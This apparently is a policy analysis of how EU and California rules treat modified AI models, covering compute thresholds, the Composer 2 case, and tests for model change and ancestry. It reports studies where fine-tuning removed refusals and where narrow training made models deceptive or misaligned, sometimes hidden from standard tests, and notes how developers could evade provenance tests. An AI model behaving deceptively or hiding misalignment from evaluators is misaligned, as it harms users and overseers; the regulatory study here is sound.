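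But the main duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the statute defines as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The supplier used 6 × 10^21 operations, so it isn't one. Neither are Firm A and Firm B, although their versions exceed 10^26 operations in total. A lawyer could argue that a modifier "used" the original's compute by building on it, but that would make anyone who fine-tuned such a model on a laptop a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

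Firm A could therefore be the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU but have no frontier developer's duties in California for the same model. The original developer must publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version, but it doesn't deploy Firm A's version. SB 53 avoids burdening small modifiers, but it also leaves nobody responsible for some very large modifications.

### A real case: Composer 2

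When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it thought few modifications might use more than a third of the original model's compute, though it expected the number to grow. A likely example came in March 2026, when Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 under its own name. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base.

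If so, Cursor used about three times the original's compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold. A modifier that contributes a share *s* of the final model's total compute has used *s*/(1 − *s*) times the original's compute, which exceeds one-third whenever *s* is above 25%. Cursor would therefore still exceed the threshold even if Robinson's estimate of its share were far too high.

His statement is a company's claim about its own work, and reports of it differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports him as saying that roughly a quarter of the *pretraining* came from the base. That wording could exclude reinforcement learning, but it would still put Cursor well above the one-third threshold. Neither version makes clear whether he counted failed experiments, which the Commission leaves out, or the generation of private training data, which it may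 include. Cursor also had a reason to stress its own contribution after users found out about the base. Under the EU rule, the same claim is evidence that Cursor is a provider.

Composer's place in the top class depends on the absolute amounts, which are less certain. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the architecture of the later Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Digital Applied (2026) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi. Only the active parameters do work on a given token, so the base's compute comes to about

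6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If it was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is slightly above the threshold but within the margin of error. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, which implies a total of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Any further training Moonshot did between the original Kimi K2 and K2.5 would raise all three totals, though Cursor's shares would stay the same.

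On these estimates, Composer 2.5 wouldn't inherit systemic-risk status from Kimi K2.5, but it would probably reach the threshold through its own total training compute. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission if it offers the model in the EU, and could argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models.

Cursor might also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but that looks difficult because the Commission counts code as text, and a model trained to write software may still be able to explain a contract or translate a letter. A regulator would have to test what remained of Kimi's other abilities after Cursor's training.

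The same goes for whether the change was significant. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. This shows progress between two Cursor products, but the Commission's test requires a comparison with the base model, Kimi K2.5. Nobody outside the company could ask for that comparison until users discovered which base model Cursor had used.

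## How much can a small modification change what a model can do?

Developers have changed models a great deal with 5% of the original compute, and sometimes with far less than 1%. Some modifications that used more compute have changed models very little. These cases are evidence against the assumption behind the one-third rule, that a modification's share of compute is a reasonable guide to how much it changes the model.

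These modifications also differ in their effects. One may add a *new capability*, meaning something the old weights couldn't do under any prompt. Another may bring out a *latent capability*, which the weights already supported but the model didn't show in ordinary use. A modification can also change a model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do or refuse to do, while leaving its abilities much the same. For example, fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with little loss of ability.

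New and latent capabilities are hard to tell apart, because a tester who doesn't find a capability has shown only that a reasonable effort didn't reveal it, not that the model lacks it.

The idea that inexpensive changes can matter is older than today's reasoning models. Davidson and three co-authors published *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* in 2023, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite it on teaching models to use tools. Since then, developers have published both training hours and test scores for some modified models, so readers can compare the training time for a change with its effect on scores.

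### DeepSeek-R1: a large gain for about 5%

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, including only 5,000 for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then applied much more reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version.

The training used questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program gave each answer a reward *r* for being correct and in the right format. The training then gave each answer a score relative to the others in its group:

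A = (r − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training made answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. DeepSeek did not show the model how to solve the problems. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million answers in total, and produced a model called R1-Zero. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 101,000 chip hours, or 3.6% of V3's total.

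R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek used it to help produce training examples for a more polished model, R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam. The whole project took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of V3's total. An outside firm would have needed more than six times as many GPU hours to reach a third of V3's total.

The share of FLOP was probably lower than the share of chip hours, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The share also depends on what the regulator counts. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's pre-trained weights, not from R1-Zero's. If the regulator treats R1-Zero only as a source of training examples, it may exclude the compute used to train R1-Zero, leaving a share of less than 2%.

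The gains varied by task. DeepSeek reports no huge improvement over V3 in software engineering, where slow tests had limited the amount of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, up from 46.6% for R1-Zero, but both models scored about 30% on short factual questions. These results depended heavily on what DeepSeek chose to train and how well it could check the answers.

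It's less clear whether the mathematical ability was new. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. The training method partly supports this view. If all 16 answers to a question are equally wrong, they all get the average reward, so none gets a positive score and the model learns nothing from that question. So the training can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Before this training, the model already solved about 55% of the hardest problems in another mathematics collection, and afterwards it solved about 90%.

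Training may also add abilities that weren't latent in the original model. As the model learns to solve moderately hard problems more reliably, it may become able to solve harder ones, and after thousands of steps these may include problems it could never have solved at the start. DeepSeek's figures don't show how much of the gain came this way.

### A thousand examples

A much smaller experiment gives stronger evidence of latent capability. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning and answers. They selected these for quality, difficulty and variety from a set of 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, for which a Google model had written the reasoning and answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip hours.

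Fine-tuning raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers also made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which didn't change the weights. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. The model also improved on larger tests, though by less. On 500 competition problems, fine-tuning alone raised its score from 84.0% to 92.6%.

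Olmo 3.1, another model with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.376 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). If Qwen's base model took a similar number of hours, training on the thousand examples added about 0.0005% to that total.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that the fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same experiment, so it isn't independent support. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in the training set were correct, which favours the idea. The model probably learned to work through a problem at length but learned little new mathematics.

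The researchers also varied the training data, which gives a direct test of compute as a measure of change:

| Training data | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7% |
| 1,000 examples chosen for variety alone | 26.7% |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random from the higher-quality ones | 36.7% |
| 1,000 examples chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% |

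With the same number of examples, the gain ranged from zero to 23 points. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip hours, 56 times as many as training on the smaller set, and the resulting model solved one more problem, a difference well within the margin of error.

More training can still help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning models, and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6%. The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so even three passes through them amount to less than 1% of a pre-training run of several trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever do as well.

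Latent capability also creates a legal difficulty, because the Commission asks whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities. If a modified model solves twice as many problems, it has changed for anyone who uses it or worries about its misuse. But the modifier could argue that the modification only revealed an ability that was already in the weights.

### When more training adds little

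Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss model family in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far fine-tuning could raise the models' dangerous capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model separately for biology and cybersecurity, then comparing the resulting models with OpenAI's o3 and with other open-weight models.

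Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one test requiring long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. But the altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

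Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the model no longer refusing questions and to its use of a web browser. If they are right, the training mainly changed the model's willingness to answer and its use of tools, and added less biological skill than the scores suggest.

In cybersecurity, the model improved slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the harder simulated-network exercises without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a promising approach, in which OpenAI had already trained it extensively.

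OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model didn't reach the "High" level in either domain. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, although it used its best training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that better tools might have raised the scores.

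A regulator can't use this study to determine how much a given share of compute changes what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but that budget isn't a measurement of the compute they used themselves. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for training gpt-oss, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. A third of that is $1.4 million, so the imagined budget could fall on either side of the one-third threshold.

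Pacchiardi and colleagues claim that adding new skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. They offer no experiment to support this and stress that researchers must measure the effects of each method. The cybersecurity result fits their claim, and so does the s1 result if the model already had the skill. The effect of a modification seems to depend on how much ability the original developer left unused. DeepSeek had given V3 very little post-training, while OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning. The same share of compute could therefore have very different effects on the two models.

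### Narrow training, broad changes in behaviour

Changes in disposition are the clearest evidence against using compute to measure a modification. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the model then became *misaligned* (prone to harmful or deceptive answers that its developer didn't intend) across a range of questions. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

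If each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would be 6 million tokens. That's about 0.00004% of the original training data for a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect with code and found that training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused it. Subtly wrong answers did so slightly more than obviously wrong ones. This should worry the hospital supplier in the worked example, which trained on more than 150 times as many tokens. A few careless discharge letters might not have the same effect as a data set in which every answer is wrong, but the supplier can't assume that training on a narrow task changes only how the model does that task.

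Later work has found the effect in many models, though not in all of them:

- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with matched models trained on secure code. Alignment fell after the insecure training in all four model families it tested. In two of them, the researchers had trained only a LoRA adapter.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. The largest increase was in deception, at 23.1 percentage points, against 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. But it also cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.
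- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

The finding by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the outcome depends partly on the base model, as it does with latent capabilities. A modifier could use the same data and compute on two models and cause a serious problem in only one.

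A modifier could also miss the problem by relying on the usual test, which asks eight open-ended questions and measures the share of misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 fine-tuned versions on those questions and on eight separate behaviours. Scores on the usual test correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (0.84), but some versions scored zero despite substantial changes in discrimination or deception. Among pairs of versions with similar test scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

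Mixing good data into the fine-tuning set doesn't reliably prevent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models looked normal on standard tests, but misalignment returned when a system prompt put them in a coding context, and it increased with the proportion of insecure code. A firm's model could therefore pass a reasonable safety test and still misbehave in the setting where customers use it most.

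### Reinforcement learning's growing share

These small modifications would matter less to the one-third rule if developers were generally moving towards much larger ones, and there's some evidence that they are. V3's post-training took about 0.2% of its total chip hours, while the work on R1 took about 5%.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 258,000 H800 hours for the reinforcement learning of a later model, MiniMax-M1. This came after continued pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 1.7 million hours at DeepSeek-V3's rate, adjusted for the number of active parameters. The reinforcement learning would then have taken roughly 15% as many hours as the continued pre-training. This estimate is rough because the two models have different architectures. Reinforcement learning would be a smaller share of all the training behind M1, since its developer started from an existing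 model.

Pre-training took most of the chip hours for the open model Olmo 3, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the share used by post-training and repeated testing as "non-trivial". For one stage of fine-tuning, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip hours in total. Under the Commission's accounting, the official figure for that stage would be a quarter of those hours if the developers discarded three of the results, and all of them if they merged all four.

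If this growth continues, more modifiers will cross the one-third threshold, as Cursor appears to have done with Composer 2. Their changes won't necessarily be more significant, because reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute on problems that the model already solves or will never solve.

### What a fixed share would catch and miss

The table compares the main cases. The shares for s1 and insecure code are rough estimates.

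| Modification | Share of original compute | Main kind of change | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% of chip hours | Latent capability, perhaps some new | No |
| s1, 1,000 examples | About 0.0005% | Latent capability | No |
| s1, 59,000 examples | About 0.03% | Latent capability | No |
| gpt-oss, biology | Unknown | Disposition, tool use and some capability | Unknown |
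| gpt-oss, cybersecurity | Unknown | Little change | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | About 0.00004% | Disposition | No |

The one-third rule would not cover any case in the table with a known or estimated share, but it would cover retraining on the scale of Composer 2, where a new capability is most plausible.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 5% would barely cover R1, and a regulator would have to lower it to 0.0005% to cover s1. The hospital supplier used ten times that share, so this lower threshold would also make the supplier a provider, along with many other firms doing routine work. It would still miss the insecure-code experiment, but would cover the version of s1 trained on examples chosen for variety alone, whose AIME score didn't improve.

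Compute is a better guide to the size of the change when the method stays the same. R1-Zero's mathematics score rose as its training went on, and 800,000 good examples improved a Qwen model more than 1,000 did. But a regulator has to compare firms that use different methods and data on different base models, and in those comparisons the share of compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

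A rule based only on compute is easier to defend for missing latent capabilities than for missing changes in disposition. The original developer can look for latent capabilities by fine-tuning its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and this is more efficient than asking every modifier to repeat the test. But a modifier chooses the data that can make a model deceptive, which the original developer may never see. The modifier is therefore in the best position to test for the damage, and the rule doesn't require it to.

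## How can a regulator measure how far a derivative differs from its original?

A modification's share of compute is a poor guide to its effect, so a regulator could instead test the original and the derivative and compare the results. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues develop two ways to do this. They treat a change in behaviour as one factor, possibly among several, in deciding whether a modified model is new.

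Both methods work only if the regulator knows which model is the original. It often won't, so it also needs ways to find out which model a derivative was built from.

### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores for broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues take the four domains and the ADeLe scoring method from the companion study on generality, so one round of testing can show both whether a model is general-purpose and how far it differs from its original.

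Suppose the original scores 3.0 for attention and search, 3.5 for comprehension and expression, 3.2 for conceptualisation and learning, and 2.8 for quantitative and logical reasoning. The derivative scores 3.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 4.0. The regulator could measure the distance between them in two ways:

- The L1 distance adds up the differences, ignoring their signs: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.4.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest single difference, which is 1.2.

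Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every ability and can add up over successive modifications. If one firm raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and another then raises its search score by 0.5, the L1 distance from the original grows from 0.5 to 1.0. The L∞ distance stays at 0.5, so more firms could each raise a different ability by 0.5 without increasing it.

The L1 distances between successive versions don't sum to the distance from the original when a later change reverses an earlier one. If the first firm raises the reasoning score by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 0.5, the steps sum to 1.0, but the model is back where it started. A running total can therefore overstate the distance from the original but never understate it, which makes it a safe first check for a model that changes continually, such as one that runs on a laptop and keeps learning from its user.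 If the total gets too high, the regulator can test the latest version directly against the original. Additivity doesn't matter for that test, and the remaining argument for L1 is that it counts every ability.

The L1 distance can also hide a large gain in one domain. A derivative that gained 0.35 in all four domains would have an L1 distance of 1.4, the same as the derivative above, which gained 1.2 in a single domain. On the human scale that Burden and colleagues propose, a gain of 1.2 would take the model from questions that about one person in 630 can answer to questions that one in 10,000 can. A regulator can avoid the problem by reporting both distances, since they come from the same tests.

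Neither distance shows whether the model got better or worse. This doesn't matter for checking whether the old documentation still describes the model, but it matters a great deal for assessing risk. A profile of abilities can also miss a change in disposition, like the one in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, but leave this for future work.

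### Comparing answers question by question

Two models can have the same profile and still give different answers to individual questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how much two models' answers agree on multiple-choice tests. It adjusts for chance because any two accurate models agree often. If two unrelated models each get 90% of the questions right, they will both be right on about 81% of them.

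CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simpler version, observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models pick the same option. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies, *a₁* and *a₂*, would reach on questions with *n* options:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions on which both pick the same wrong option, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. For two models with 80% accuracy and four options per question, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If the models actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative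 score means less agreement than chance.

To calculate observed agreement, the full version multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all the questions. This captures more information than the simpler version, but it can give an exact copy of a model a CAPA score of 0. This happens, for example, if the model gives 80% probability to the right answer on every question and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with the copy is then 0.653, the same as the expected agreement. A regulator using probabilities would therefore have to compare the original with itself first and use that score as the baseline. The simpler version gives an exact copy a score of 1 if the model always answers the same way, though Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it predicts changes in behaviour less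 well.

Some evidence suggests that CAPA measures a real similarity. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them on CAPA (the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84). The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a CAPA threshold could become outdated as unrelated models converge.

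A derivative can differ greatly from its original on one measure and hardly at all on the other. If it answers the easy questions exactly as before but also solves much harder ones, its profile may change far more than its CAPA score. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because CAPA depends more on which questions are chosen, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of benchmarks.

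### Would a broad profile miss one dangerous skill?

A profile could easily miss a narrow but dangerous change. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit a regulator looking for broad changes, but not one that wants to catch a model becoming better at a few specific tasks. In the invented example, the derivative improved across the whole domain of quantitative and logical reasoning. A derivative that had only become better at growing dangerous viruses might barely change any of the four scores. L∞ wouldn't help, because it only picks out the largest change among the same four broad domains.

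CAPA has the same weakness on a broad test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are about nerve agents, and the original gets all 100 wrong. The derivative gets them all right and answers everything else as before. The two models would disagree on every question in a test of only those 100, but they agree on 99% of the full test, so CAPA is about 0.97 if their overall accuracy is around 80%.

A regulator can aim CAPA at a particular domain by choosing the questions, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. But the derivative's agreement with the original would fall just as far if it had forgotten everything about nerve agents as if it had learned more about them. An ordinary score on the same questions would show whether the skill had improved or declined, so it's the better measure of danger. It would make sense for a regulator to use the broad profile to decide whether a model's documentation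 is out of date, and to test each dangerous skill separately, as company safety policies already do.

### Predicting the change without testing

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider *proxy metrics* for modifiers who need an answer before they start training. These metrics describe the modification and might predict its effect. They include the money and compute spent, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration.

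| Modification | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Strength of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Applies | Applies | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
| Distillation | Applies | Applies | As for fine-tuning, plus features of the teacher |
| Unlearning (making a model forget something) | Applies | Applies | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning (cutting out parts of the network) | Applies | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
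| Quantisation | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Strength of the quantisation, such as bits per weight |

The Commission's one-third rule uses only compute, which by this classification does not measure the effect of quantisation. This gap is fairly harmless because quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse.

The proxies are only useful if they predict changes in behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol to find out:

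1. Choose one method of modification and the metrics that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those metrics systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If a metric predicts the distance well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for that metric.

The regulator could concentrate on popular methods, such as LoRA fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation. For example, researchers could quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, then test them all. This protocol is sound, but the three models are small and old, so somebody would have to show that the results also hold for a model with a trillion parameters.

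There's reason to doubt that simple proxies will work for fine-tuning. Variety of data is one such proxy, but in s1, fine-tuning on examples chosen purely for variety didn't improve the model's mathematics score. A good proxy would have to reflect what the model learns from the data, which may be easier to measure by testing the model afterwards.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would let a provider calculate, before release, the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

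They set no thresholds for profiles, CAPA or the proxies. They regard setting them as a policy choice that would also require data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new. In the study on generality, GPT-4o's average score is 0.17 higher than that of Llama 3.1 405B. If GPT-4o is ahead in all four domains, the L1 distance between them is about 0.7, half the distance between the original and its derivative in the invented example. Two unrelated models from different companies can therefore have more similar profiles than a model and its own derivative, so a short distance is not evidence that one model was derived from the other.

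### What public records show about descent

To identify a model's base, a regulator can start with the model's documentation. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, uploaders can name the base model in the metadata and describe their own model on a page called a *model card*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this information to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations, and some families ran to nearly 40 generations.

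These trees include only the links that uploaders recorded. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. It also gives two figures for models without a card, over 50% and over 60%, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that a third lacked one. The figures may differ partly because of differences in what counts as a card. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered more than 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card and about 60% had either no card or an uninformative one.

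Even informative model cards often list only the model at the root of the family, not the immediate parent. If the one-third rule requires a later modifier to compare its compute with the immediate parent's, many cards wouldn't show which model to use.

Records also get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. The derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 recorded parent–child links. The new licence was usually more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. A condition that bars use in the EU, or requires modifiers to report their changes, could disappear in the same way.

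Software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and modification-method fields empty. Their program predicts the missing entries from the model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With those predictions, the number of chains in which they could trace the methods rose about fourfold, from 31,795 to 131,788. The abstract calls this an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the added chains' share of the new total. The program mostly helps to show *how* a developer made a derivative from a parent that is already on record. A regulator can't rely on it to reveal a parent that the developer wants to hide, because the developer can edit the configuration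 file.

Downloads indicate which models people use better than a count of models does. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pre-training and 4% to quantised models. Of these methods, continued pre-training is the most likely to use a third of the original's compute, so modifications that might cross the Commission's threshold may be more widely used than the Commission expected.

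### Testing two sets of weights

A regulator that has both models' weights can check whether they share an origin without relying on the documentation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models started from separate random weights.

The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so a developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The test therefore matches the units in one model to the most similar units in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. The result is a p-value, the probability that the positions would agree at least this closely if the models were independent.

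Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and detected all 69 related pairs. For the Llama 2 derivatives they list, the p-values were below 10^-300. One of these, Llemma, was a fine-tune of a fine-tune and had trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's training data. If a model's size is unchanged, training compute grows roughly in proportion to tokens, so this exceeds the one-third threshold. A modification large enough to make the modifier a new provider can therefore still leave the model's ancestry easy to detect.

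The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a cut-off. At 0.001, the test wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand. A regulator that compared one suspect model with a million candidates would then get about 1,000 false alarms. It could avoid most of them with a much stricter cut-off, because related pairs score far below 0.001.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version, which separately matches two sets of internal signals that a developer would have to shuffle in the same way. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. This version works across different architectures and still detected related models after single layers were retrained from scratch. It also identified the layers that Meta probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B. It has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results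 for 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like valid p-values.

Neither version of the test can determine whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from the same base. If the hospital supplier's model and Firm A's model both came from the same base, the test would show that they were related but could not rule out that one firm had copied the other.

### Testing a model through its answers

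Many developers don't release weights, so an outside investigator may only be able to send a model questions. A *fingerprint* is a set of questions to which a model and its derivatives tend to give the same unusual answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) builds one from multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. It keeps a question only if the original strongly prefers one wrong answer and still gives it when the options are reordered, and if an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer.

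In one illustration with Qwen-2.5-7B as the original, a related model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 questions chosen this way, and an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the related model matched the original on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so the choice of questions greatly affects how well the test separates related models from unrelated ones.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often two models predict the same next token with how often unrelated models do. It reports that using more prompts finds more true relatives but can also produce more false matches, because the test starts to pick up models that are merely similar.

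| Test | Access to the original | Access to the suspect | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight test for models with the same architecture | Weights | Weights | Found all 69 related pairs; the tester sets the false-alarm rate |
| Robust weight test | Weights | Weights | Found all related pairs tested; no guaranteed false-alarm rate |
| Stemma | The model's scores for possible next tokens | Text answers | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated ones |
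| Next-token comparison | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Found 80–90% of related models; 5–10% of its matches were wrong |

Stemma did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a separate test of its robustness to different deployment settings. But a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a regulator that screens many models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are secret derivatives of the original. Stemma would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so more than half of its matches would be false. A match is a good reason to ask for the weights, but it isn't enough to justify a fine.

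The reported rates also depend on nobody trying to evade the test. A provider that recognised the questions could block them or change its model's answers.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

A weight test can't link a student model to its teacher if the developer trained the student from random weights on the teacher's outputs. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent of its teacher, which is correct for a test of weights. If the developer in the worked example made its eight-billion-parameter student this way, the test would find no link to the base model. If the developer instead made the student by cutting down the base model's network, the robust test would probably find the link, as it did for Llama 3.2.

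Fingerprints have a better chance of detecting a student trained from random weights, because the student may copy its teacher's unusual mistakes. However, Stemma's 87.8% comes from pairs in which one developer had altered a model's weights, so it doesn't measure how often the method would detect a distilled student. A match could also be innocent, because public web pages now contain a lot of text written by AI models, and a developer may have trained on the teacher's answers without knowing it.

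The original developer could prepare for this by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the text its model produces. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that a student model can learn to reproduce the pattern, but that further fine-tuning can remove it. A regulator investigating distillation will therefore often need evidence from outside the model, such as the student's training data and the original developer's records of which customers bought large volumes of output.

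## How did arms-control treaties count weapons with more than one role?

Testing every version of an AI model is slow and expensive, and the owner can alter the model again afterwards. From the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with weapons. The same bomber could carry nuclear cruise missiles, nuclear bombs or conventional bombs, and neither side could watch the other load it. The negotiators relied on *counting rules*, treaty provisions that set how many units a weapon counts as, regardless of what it carries.

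### Why negotiators counted by rule

A crew can load or unload a bomber within hours. In the 1970s each side checked the other's forces mainly by satellite, which could photograph a bomber on a runway but couldn't see into its bomb bay. Even an inspector on the spot would learn only what the bomber was carrying that day, and could infer little from that about what it would carry in a war.

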